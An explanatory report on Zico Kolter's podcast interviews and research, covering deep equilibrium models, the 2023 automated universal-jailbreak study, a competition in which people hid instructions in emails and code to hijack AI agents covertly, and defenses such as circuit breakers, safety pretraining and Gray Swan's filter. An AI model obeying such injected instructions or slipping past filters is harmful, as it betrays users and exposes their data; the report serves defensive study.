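# Zico Kolter's podcast interviews on attacks on language models and machine learning research

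## Before 2023: Kolter's career and deep equilibrium models

J. Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. He also chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He studies how machine learning systems work and how they fail, especially when someone deliberately attacks them.

Kolter had been at Carnegie Mellon University for 12 years when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Much of his earlier work combined machine learning with optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function, and he applied it to sustainability and smart energy systems. He was chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence when he gave the talk *Equilibrium approaches to deep learning*. Datadog's 2025 speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists him as a Chief Expert at Bosch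 and as co-founder and chief technical advisor of Gray Swan, an AI security company.

OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to its board on August 8, 2024. The committee he now chairs can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. It had four members when Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press interview with him. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he has sat on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and attended the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. He was still chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the committee. So Kolter talks about AI security as an academic, but also as co-founder of a firm that sells it and as an overseer of a leading developer.

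This report takes Kolter's views mostly from seven interviews. The earliest is The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*, from September 2023. A year later he appeared on the venture capital podcast 20VC. In 2025 he took questions from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (February), spoke to WIRED, and appeared on Carnegie Mellon's own podcast (October). He appeared on The MAD Podcast in May 2026, and in June he and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recorded Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*.

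A few terms recur throughout. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's policies. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to see that make an image classifier mislabel it. A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account.

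### Deep equilibrium models

Before his research turned mainly to language models, Kolter spent several years on a question about the depth of neural networks. A conventional network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer below produced (the hidden state), transforms it using adjustable weights, and passes the result up. To train the network, a program compares the final output with the right answer, then works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward calculation, called backpropagation, uses the hidden state from every layer, so the program has to store all of them, and memory use grows in proportion to depth.

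The usual explanation for why neural networks have many layers is that early layers pick out simple features and later layers combine them into abstractions. Kolter called this "the story we all tell" in the slides of a 2022 talk, *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, and then proposed replacing all the layers with a single one.

The proposal dates from 2019. Several teams had found that a network could use the same weights in every layer and still compete with the best results of the day. Bai, Kolter and Koltun, in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), asked what happens to such a network as it gets deeper. Write f for the shared layer, x for the input and z for the hidden state. Each layer computes f(z, x) and hands the result to the next as its new z. The three researchers observed that successive layers changed z less and less, until it settled at a value that one more layer would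 leave alone:

z* = f(z*, x)

Such a value is a fixed point of f. They hypothesized this convergence for suitable layers and supported it with experiments, but did not prove it in general. If the network is going to end up at z* anyway, one can skip building the layers, define the output as z*, and find it by whatever method is quickest.

For example, a network whose hidden state is a single number z might update it with f(z) = wz + x, where w = 0.5 and x = 1. Applying f repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A deep network with shared weights applies f once per layer, so it gets closer to 2 with each layer but never reaches it. A root-finding algorithm can instead solve f(z) − z = 0. Newton's method uses the slope of f(z) − z to set the size of each step. Because that function is a straight line here, the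 method reaches 2 in one step.

In a real network z is a long vector, and the slope becomes a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. Inverting it takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which starts with a rough guess at the inverse and corrects it after each step according to how much the function changed. In the one-number case, the method first moves from 0 to 1, as plain repetition would. Over that step f(z) − z falls from 1 to 0.5, which determines the slope, and the next step goes to 2.

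The larger payoff comes in training. To adjust w, one has to know how z* changes when w does. Differentiating both sides of z* = wz* + x gives

dz*/dw = z* + w · dz*/dw

The right side has two terms because a change in w alters the final step directly and also alters the z* that the step starts from. Collecting terms gives dz*/dw = z*/(1 − w), which is 2 × 2 = 4. Solving for the fixed point first gives the same answer, since the derivative of z* = x/(1 − w) with respect to w is x/(1 − w)², which is also 4. Backpropagation through a stack of layers approaches this value, giving 2.75 with four layers and 3.25 with five, but the program has to keep every intermediate value to compute these derivatives.

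For a full network with weights θ, the same steps lead to

dz*/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix and both derivatives take their values at z*. Nothing on the right depends on the route by which the solver reached z*, so the program can throw the route away. In practice it does not form the inverse either. It solves an equivalent linear system, which requires only products of a vector with the Jacobian. Training then needs the memory of one layer, however deep the network is in effect.

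In principle, one layer applied repeatedly can replace many different ones. For example, a single wide layer can replace ten distinct layers if it has ten slots, one for each old layer's output. Each application computes slot two from slot one, slot three from slot two, and so on. After ten applications, all the slots hold their final values and further applications change nothing, so the result is a fixed point. The width this requires grows linearly with the number of layers replaced. Bai and colleagues also proved that stacking one equilibrium model on another adds no expressive power, since a solver can treat the two hidden states as one longer vector and find both at once. These results only cover what a model can represent, and such a model may still be slow to run or hard to train.

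### The 2019 results and their cost

The team built equilibrium versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the trellis network, a convolutional design of their own. In a transformer, each position in a text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. The main test was WikiText-103, a corpus of more than 100 million words. Models were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is effectively choosing among at each point, so lower is better.

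| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellis network, 70 layers | 180M | 29.2 | 24.7 GB |
| The same, with gradient checkpointing | 180M | 29.2 | 5.2 GB |
| Equilibrium trellis network | 180M | 29.0 | 3.3 GB |
| Transformer-XL, 16 layers | 165M | 24.3 | 8.5 GB |
| Equilibrium transformer | 172M | 24.2 | 2.7 GB |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers, adaptive embedding | 110M | 23.6 | 9.0 GB |
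| Equilibrium transformer, adaptive embedding | 110M | 23.2 | 3.7 GB |

The equilibrium versions matched or slightly beat their layered counterparts, and *Deep Equilibrium Models* reports that they used up to 88% less memory, excluding word embeddings. This was an advance in 2019 because the best-known earlier attempts to treat depth as continuous had gone little further than classifying handwritten digits.

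Other results in the paper are less favorable to the equilibrium model. Gradient checkpointing, an older technique that discards most hidden states and recomputes them during the backward pass, had already cut the trellis network's memory use from 24.7 to 5.2 GB without changing the network. A much larger Transformer-XL, which the team did not try to match, had the best perplexity in the comparison, 18.7. Part of that model's memory use came from wide layers and large batches, which an equilibrium formulation does not reduce.

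In exchange for the saving, training took 2.82 times as long as for an 18-layer transformer, and running the finished model took 1.76 times as long. The ratios against the 70-layer trellis network were 2.40 and 1.64. The abstract's phrase "similar computational requirements" understates these differences. The solver also needed more steps as training went on, perhaps because training enlarged the Jacobian and so made the fixed point harder to find. Stopping the solver early recovered some speed with little loss of quality, and a limit of 30 steps was enough on sequences of 75 words, but accuracy collapsed with a much looser stopping rule.

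### Guaranteeing a solution

All of this assumed that a fixed point existed and that the solver would reach it. In the one-number example, if w = 1.5 and x = 1, there is a fixed point at −2, since 1.5 × (−2) + 1 = −2, but repetition from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keeps moving away from it. If w = 1 instead, there is no fixed point. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and they can then have several fixed points. For example, z = ReLU(1.5z − 1) has the solutions 0 and 2, and which one a solver finds can depend on where it starts. Because the weights change throughout training, these problems can arise partway through. The 2019 models kept their layers' outputs within limits, which makes the problems less likely but doesn't rule them out.

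In *Deep equilibrium models via monotone operators*, Kolter acknowledged that existing work had not established whether fixed points exist or are unique, and had computed them largely by heuristics. He addressed this with Ezra Winston and others by restricting the weights. In one dimension, a monotone operator is a function that never decreases. If it also rises everywhere at no less than some positive rate, it crosses zero exactly once. For the equation z = ReLU(wz + x), the relevant function is (1 − w)z − x, which rises at such a rate whenever w is below 1, guaranteeing exactly one fixed point.

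When the weights form a matrix W, the matching condition is that the symmetric part of I − W has no eigenvalue below some positive number m. The group built W out of two other matrices so that the condition always holds:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

Training can then adjust A and B freely, and W never leaves the region where a unique solution exists.

Even when a fixed point exists, plain repetition may not reach it. With w = −3 and x = 1, the only fixed point is 0.25, but repetition starting from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Kolter's second ingredient, a family of algorithms called operator splitting methods, deals with this. The simplest of them moves only part of the way to the next value at each step. If it moves a tenth of the way, the sequence begins 0, 0.1, 0.16, 0.196 and converges to 0.25.

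Kolter said in his Toronto talk that the restriction also makes the Lipschitz constants of some of these models easy to control. A Lipschitz constant is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. In the linear example it is 1/(1 − w), so with w = 0.5 a change of 0.1 in x changes z* by 0.2. An adversarial example uses a small change in the input to cause a large change in the output, which a low enough Lipschitz constant makes impossible. This connects Kolter's work on architecture to his work on robustness, meaning how well a model keeps to its intended behavior when someone is trying to make it fail.

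### What became of the idea

Equilibrium models did not replace layered ones, probably in large part because of the tradeoff measured in 2019. They ran more slowly, and checkpointing could provide most of the same memory savings anyway. A company serving a model to millions of people would also face the slowdown on every request, while the memory saving comes only in training. The custom solvers were inconvenient too. *TorchDEQ*, a software library for equilibrium models, appeared in 2023, four years after the original paper.

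Kolter's group kept finding uses for the method. In 2023 Geng, Pokle and Kolter applied it to diffusion models, which generate an image over many small steps, to produce the image in a single step. Theorists have also kept studying deep equilibrium models. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) examines how the models learn and draws on other studies of their expressive power and of what they gain from extra computation after training.

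The idea remains most relevant to test-time compute, the work a trained model does on a particular problem. Much recent progress has come from letting models do more of this work. Bear and Hare begin their university lecture, *Implicit Models and Test-Time Compute*, with the question of how deep a network should be. An equilibrium model can be as deep as the input requires, because the solver runs until z settles. Looped or recurrent-depth language models, a line of work from 2025 and 2026, also have a shared block of layers that can run more times on a harder problem. But they generally make a chosen number of passes and backpropagate through some or all of them, instead of using a solver and an implicit gradient.

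### Mimetic initialization

Kolter's other architectural project from this period concerns how to choose a network's initial weights. The standard choice is small random numbers. Transformers that start this way do badly on small datasets, so practitioners usually adapt a network already trained on a large dataset. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023), Trockman and Kolter looked inside such pretrained networks for patterns simple enough to write down by hand.

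They found two patterns. An attention layer scores pairs of positions by multiplying their vectors by a query matrix and a key matrix, then gathers information from the high-scoring positions through two more matrices, value and projection. In pretrained image models, the product of query and key tended to resemble the identity matrix, and the product of value and projection tended to resemble the identity with its sign reversed. The first pattern means that two positions score highly when their contents are alike. With random weights, the score has no such relation to content.

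Trockman and Kolter set the two products to approximately these values, using a formula that needs no data, and then trained as usual. Image classifiers that started this way learned faster and became more accurate than those that started from random weights.

The discussion on The Cognitive Revolution went well beyond image classifiers. It covered initialization as an alternative to pretraining when data are scarce, as a neglected way to build assumptions into a network, and as a possible way to write a structure such as a grammar into the weights without any training. The last idea is speculative, because the paper's evidence comes mainly from images and a grammar is far more intricate than a near-identity matrix. Initialization filled roughly the last forty minutes of the episode, after an hour and a half on the jailbreak research that Kolter and Zou had published that July.

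## 2023 and 2024: why language models can still be jailbroken

*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an automated search could produce text that undid the safety training of open models, and that the same text often worked on commercial models the search had not used. Kolter was one of the six authors. People had been jailbreaking ChatGPT by hand for months, as The New York Times (2023) noted when it covered the paper, but now a program could produce new jailbreaks without relying on human ingenuity.

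The team built a test set of 500 harmful requests. The attack mostly succeeded on open models. On commercial models, the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that make a model break its policy) was about 87% for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM 2 and 47% for GPT-4, but only 2% for Anthropic's Claude 2. These figures count a request as a success if any of several attack texts worked.

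### What safety training leaves in place

Kolter (2023) explained the weakness that December in a talk also called *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A model first learns to predict internet text, which includes descriptions of how to do harmful things. He estimated the amount of text at roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Safety training then uses a much smaller set of examples of refusing harmful requests, and the model generalizes to requests it has never seen. Kolter considered this very effective in normal use, but it doesn't erase what the model learned earlier, and he said developers have "just kind of plastered over it".

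This is plausible because a language model gives every possible next token some probability, which training can make tiny but not zero. Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model starts to comply with a certain request from 50% to 0.01%. The lower figure applies to that wording of the request, and different surrounding text can raise it again. The 2023 result supports Kolter here, because the researchers' text contained none of the harmful knowledge in the model's answers.

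This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also fool image classifiers, which have no forbidden knowledge and no training in refusal. Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model would limit what a jailbreak can extract, but it wouldn't make the model harder to manipulate. The 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution covered one way to remove it, filtering the training data, and Kolter (2025), in *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, listed safety during pretraining among the directions making progress. Even a filtered model might work out a harmful answer by connecting facts that are harmless separately.

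### Too many inputs to check

Another common explanation is that no developer can cover all the possible inputs. Llama 2, one of the open models in the study, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ different texts of twenty tokens. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and co-author of the 2023 paper, made the more practical point that a model may refuse a question, but there are "a million and one ways" to ask it again.

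Kolter was less sure that the space is so large in practice, because the automated search sometimes arrived at phrases that people had already found by hand. That would be very unlikely if working jailbreaks were scattered evenly among 10⁹⁰ texts. He took it as a hint that the useful part of the space is smaller than it looks, and that developers might be able to restrict it. The Cognitive Revolution episode also covered the finding that attacks became less effective when the search had to produce fluent text, which suggests the same thing. But people often write fluent jailbreaks, so blocking all gibberish would stop only some of the attacks.

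The number of inputs matters because a developer has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini considered a defense that holds 70% of the time and pointed out that an attacker can try four times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Against a defense that holds 99% of the time, 69 attempts give slightly better than even odds. A company can suspend an account that keeps trying, but it can't see what someone does with a private copy of an open model. Training a model on known attacks doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Kolter said, an attacker with access to the weights just finds a different one.

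### Randomized smoothing and its limits

Kolter had worked for years on the same problem in image classifiers, where one kind of guarantee does exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method in which a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added to its pixels, and the majority label is the answer. A small change to the original image barely affects which noisy copies are likely, so it can't change many of their labels.

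Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. A change of size d can reduce that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority until this falls to one half, which happens when d reaches

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. No change smaller than R can alter the answer.

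On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method classified 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical image, moves each color value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale. The same classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, compared with about 76% for an undefended one.

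Text has no comparable measure of a small change. Swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Someone writing a jailbreak also has no original to stay close to, and can add as much text as the model will accept. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proves a guarantee for text, but it covers only additions up to a set length and depends on a filter that recognizes the harmful request once the additions are removed.

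In his December 2023 talk, Kolter said that ten years of work on images had brought little or no progress. He was judging defenses by whether anyone uses them, which explains an assessment that seems harsh given his own theorem. Nobody accepted the defenses because they degraded performance too much.

### Why one attack works on many models

Kolter was not surprised that an attacker with full access to a model could break it, but he was surprised that the same text worked on other companies' models. He said that nobody knew why, and he rejected similar architectures as the cause. A better possible explanation was that the group had mostly attacked Vicuna, an open model that was trained on ChatGPT's answers and may have inherited its weaknesses. This fits the high success rate against GPT-3.5, but Kolter thought it could not explain the success on other models.

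He considered overlapping pretraining data the most likely cause. He drew on image research by Aleksander Madry's group, which found that photographs contain patterns that mean nothing to people but help a classifier predict the right label. In one experiment, the group altered images until a network assigned them to the wrong class, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels. The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the patterns it had learned from must have been informative. Models trained on similar data would learn similar patterns and share the resulting weaknesses. Kolter suggested that some apparently random strings may likewise carry information for a language model, because treating them as "do what I tell you" helps it predict text.

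The 2% figure for Claude 2 doesn't fit this hypothesis well, since Anthropic presumably trained it on much of the same internet data. Kolter suspected that something else was protecting Claude, and said his group could still break it with a little manual work. A separate defense could have hidden a weakness the models share, but the 2023 results don't show whether one did.

By June 2026 Kolter had another reason to worry about shared weaknesses. He told Latent Space that almost everyone now relies on a few models, so a flaw in a widely used coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code exposes all of its users at once.

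### Expecting models to behave like software

In the same interview, Kolter said that AI systems behave very differently from the software people are used to. They can be tricked much as people can, and sometimes in ways that would never fool a person, so anyone deploying them needs a different approach to security. This difference helps explain why companies put models in risky positions more than why the models fail.

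Kolter came closer to a cause in his 2023 talk, where he compared tokens to bytecode, the low-level instructions that a program executes. On this view, a model that reads a stranger's text is running untrusted code. Ordinary software has had a similar problem, when attackers typed database commands into web forms, and programmers dealt with it by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both in a single stream of tokens and can rely only on its training to tell them apart. This also allows indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads. Kolter did not expect larger models to solve the problem. He told Latent Space that safety, unlike most abilities, has not traditionally come with size.

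### Publishing the attack

The group told the companies a little before publication, then released its code, its data and some of the attacks. Kolter thought this was the right strategy because businesses were going to build on these models anyway and needed to know about the weakness to decide where to use them. He also thought that a misbehaving chatbot did little damage at the time.

Publishing the code could help attackers as well as researchers, and the code could keep producing new attacks after companies had blocked the published ones. Carlini argues in *The Adversarial Mind* that researchers have to demonstrate how easy such attacks are because the people who already know won't write papers about it. This is a good argument for publishing the finding but a weaker one for publishing working code, although other researchers need code to check a result and test defenses against it.

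As far as Kolter could tell, the labs at first only blocked the exact string that had appeared in the press. Around October 2023 the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then back out of it. Kolter inferred that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it got in the way of normal use, though he couldn't confirm this. He saw the choice as economic, since a defense that inconveniences everyone to stop a tiny number of bad uses may not be worth having in a chatbot. He made these comments eight months before he joined OpenAI's board.

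That December, Meta released Llama Guard, a filter model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Kolter's group attacked it the same day and found text that made it label harmful requests as safe. Meta had not claimed that Llama Guard would withstand such attacks, but Kolter found it strange to have a moderation tool that relied on people not trying to get around it.

The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers had worked on the paper, was more cautious than Kolter. In *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, it advised against trusting AI systems wherever a malicious user could exploit them, until research on defenses succeeded. Kolter also wanted heavy investment in defenses, but he said he used ChatGPT all the time and would keep deploying such models wherever failure would do little harm or something else limited the damage. Zou and colleagues later described a "gold rush" of research on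 both attacks and defenses after their paper. They are quoted on the website of Gray Swan, which sells AI security, but the field has clearly grown.

### Was there anything to worry about?

Kolter accepted the objection that much of what a jailbroken chatbot revealed in 2023 was already on the web. He said he could find far worse material online than in his own demonstration, and that the chatbot's instructions might not even work. So the 2023 finding is poor evidence that chatbots at the time made dangerous knowledge much easier to get.

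He gave two reasons to care anyway. Companies had already begun to put language models inside larger systems that process other people's data, where an attacker could gain access to private files and not just an answer to a forbidden question. His longer-term concern was that models would become vastly more capable while the methods for controlling them stayed as brittle. A jailbreak could then give an attacker more than a web search does, because the model could do things that no website explains. By the time Latent Space interviewed him in 2026, jailbreaks were widely discussed because of a US export control directive covering Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

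### Open-weight models

The 2023 research depended on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The group needed access to the internal numbers of Vicuna and Llama 2 for its search, and outsiders did not have that access to GPT-4, PaLM 2 or Claude 2. Open weights therefore let academics find a weakness in commercial products that the companies' own testing had not fixed, but they also gave attackers the same opportunity.

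Releasing a model's weights also removes the defenses that a company can put around it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a filter and can remove its safety training with a little more training. AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) discusses this problem and the comparison between open models and internet search. A developer also can't recall a model once its weights are released.

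On 20VC in September 2024, Kolter rejected the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, an analogy sometimes used to argue for keeping model weights secret. It fits badly because millions of people use AI for ordinary work and outside researchers have helped find its flaws. But Kolter had reasoned in 2023 that jailbreaks did little harm because the models could do little harm. If so, the case for releasing weights gets weaker as models become more capable.

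## 2025 and 2026: how far defenses can go

Kolter told The MAD Podcast in May 2026 that waiting for the next model, the usual remedy when a language model isn't good enough at a task, had not worked for robustness. "You can't just sort of trust models to get safer by getting bigger," he said, in a passage that the Chinese-language digest *AI 行业热点* (2026) transcribed. On Latent Space a month later, he took back the word "safer" and said, more precisely, that making a model bigger does not make it more robust against attackers. Models were getting better at resisting attacks, he said, but only because developers explicitly trained them to.

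### The evidence on scale

Fredrikson supported the claim with a plot from a prompt-injection competition that Gray Swan had run. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Participants hid instructions in material such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

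The plot shows each model's attack success rate against its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions used as a rough measure of general ability. The correlation is −0.31, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means that success rates fall in a straight line as scores rise. With only 13 models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if ability and robustness were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

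Kolter added that larger models also get more safety training, which could account for even this slight correlation. That helps his argument, but it also means the plot can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The sample of 13 models is also too small to rule out a sizable effect, since the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.3. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did better, with 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. A direct test would need models of several sizes trained by the same recipe, which the competition didn't have. The plot is consistent with Kolter's claim but is weak evidence for it.

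Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 successful attacks and retried them on all the competing models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. So a customer who waited for the next Gemini would have got a more robust model. Kolter's claim is about developers, who can't expect that improvement without working for it.

Training for robustness doesn't always succeed either. Meta had trained one of the 13 models, SecAlign 70B, specifically to resist prompt injection, but it was still among the open-weight models, which were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 that had beaten Opus worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Safety training had apparently blocked the easy attacks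 on Opus but not those that exploit a weakness most models share.

### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to start its answer with a refusal. If a jailbreak gets the model past the refusal, little prevents it from finishing a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Kolter co-authored the paper as an adviser to Gray Swan.

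The method retrains a finished model to change the hidden states that pass between its layers. It starts with two copies of the model, one that stays frozen and one that gets a small set of adjustable weights. The researchers also prepare two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers. If the model already refuses well, they leave out the requests, because these would trigger a refusal. The second contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

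Both copies then read the same text. Let h be the frozen copy's hidden state and h′ the state of the copy in training. On harmful text, the training program tries to reduce

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On ordinary text, the program tries to reduce

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

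which is the distance between the two states.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the frozen copy's state is (3, 4). If the other copy also produces (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 1. If its state turns to (4, 3), the loss is 0.96, and at (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to the original, the loss is 0. Turning the state further doesn't reduce the loss, which can't go below zero. On ordinary text, moving from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) would produce a retain loss of about 7.1, so training discourages this change.

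The program adds the two losses, with almost all the weight on rerouting at first. The weight shifts gradually until both losses count equally at the end. If a jailbreak later gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the model's hidden states no longer lead to the rest of that answer, and the text breaks off or stops making sense.

The appeal of this approach is that a developer doesn't have to anticipate every way of asking. The training needs examples of harmful answers, which are easier to cover than the endless requests that might produce them. Zou and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, which trains a model on known attacks, using versions of the open model Mistral 7B:

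| Measure | Original model | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Attack success rate, 2023 automated search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against the 2023 search, the attack used in that training, but it did much worse on average and made the model noticeably less useful. Circuit breakers barely reduced conversation quality. On Llama 3 8B, they cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%.

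The strongest evidence against such results came in October 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses, including circuit breakers, and found that most failed against attacks adapted to them. The 2024 figures therefore show how circuit breakers handle attacks that already existed, and a determined attacker would do better.

### Safety pretraining

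Circuit breakers are still applied after a model has learned from the internet. Kolter had complained in 2023 that developers were plastering over what a model learned during this pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), with Kolter as senior author, changed the pretraining itself.

The team first used automated classifiers to score the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5. Filtering out everything harmful would also have removed history and science that a model should be trained on, so they used another language model to rewrite much of the harmful text with an explanation. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

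They turned the worst material, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then into articles making the same moral points. Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages that remained in the training data. The model learns to predict the tag when harmful text is coming. When it later writes an answer, a search procedure compares possible continuations and selects those where the tag is unlikely.

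On the team's safety tests, the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall, but the model refused some harmless requests. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well on a leading model.

Safety pretraining seems to last longer than safety training added afterward. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that it largely survives when someone later fine-tunes the model, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can modify them. The paper also found that it made models less useful in general, and called repeating the process for every new model prohibitively expensive. It explores transferring safety from a small pretrained model to others instead. A developer would also have to decide on its policies before pretraining starts, but a business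 that deploys the model may have its own rules that the developer could not have foreseen.

### A filter outside the model

Gray Swan sells a product for those businesses called Cygnal, a filter model that checks all the text an agent sends and receives against a policy the customer has written in ordinary language. Kolter and Fredrikson co-founded Gray Swan and have a commercial interest in both Cygnal and Shade, its automated red-teaming system. If models don't become robust by growing, companies have more reason to buy a filter, so the claim about scale is also a sales argument. Both are also senior authors on the competition paper, although it has co-authors at several AI developers and at government institutes in the UK and US, and the team released its test software for others to use.

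Kolter said on Latent Space that a filter is most useful when a company's rules are specific but too loose to write as software permissions. Many companies first try putting the rules in the prompt. Fredrikson said this helps a little, but the model has to keep track of the rules while doing a long, difficult task. Successful prompt injections exploit this by creating confusion about which rules apply.

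Suppose an agent is summarizing a salesperson's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. Dutta Gupta (2026), in *Gray Swan integration with TrueFoundry*, describes how the checks work in TrueFoundry's gateway, software that passes messages between a company's applications and the models they use:

1. The gateway can check the salesperson's request before it reaches the model.
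2. When the email tool returns the messages, the gateway can check them before the agent reads them.
3. If the agent plans to send the list, the gateway can check that tool call before it runs.
4. At each check, Cygnal returns a verdict and the rules that the text appears to break, and the gateway blocks the text or lets it pass.

Fredrikson considered an agent's planned action more important than the text it receives. A company may want to know that its coding agent has read a prompt injection, but it may not want the agent to abandon three hours of work over an instruction the agent was going to ignore anyway.

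A filter model is itself a language model, so people can attack it too, as Kolter's group did with Llama Guard in 2023. Kolter's answer in 2026 was to specialize the filter. Gray Swan trains Cygnal on the attacks that its red teaming discovers, and he said that the job is much easier for a model built only for it. But the independent benchmark *TraceSafe* tested 13 general language models and 7 specialized filters on more than 1,000 sequences of tool calls, and found that success depended more on how well a model handled structured data than on its safety training. A specialized filter could have both strengths, but training on attacks may not be what matters most for checking tool calls.

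### Security and usability

A filter that blocks everything stops every attack but is useless. For filters that block selectively, the share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how rare attacks are. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them malicious, a filter that catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly stops 0.5% of legitimate ones would catch 9.9 malicious calls on average and stop about 50 legitimate ones. Only about 10 of its roughly 60 alerts would be real. These figures are illustrative, not Cygnal's.

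Five out of six of those alerts are mistakes, so a person reviewing them may start approving them without looking. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. A better filter would reduce either false alarms or missed attacks without increasing the other. In this example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would remove about 40 of the 60 alerts.

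Catching more attacks would barely change the number of alerts. Gray Swan's *AI Threat Detection & Response That Adapts Faster Than Attackers* advertises a 99.98% block rate for its Agent Shield product. That would stop an extra tenth of one malicious call in the example, compared with a 99% rate. The difference could still matter a lot, since one stolen database may be a disaster, but a buyer also needs the false-alarm rate to know whether employees will tolerate the filter. Any block rate also depends on which attacks the company tested.

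The filter also adds delay, though apparently not much. Gray Swan (2026) says checking an incoming request typically takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, and TrueFoundry's gateway can run the check while the main model is working. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the documentation for another gateway, describes a setting that lets requests through if the check returns an error. The setting is on by default, so during an outage the agent would keep working without protection unless the customer had changed it.

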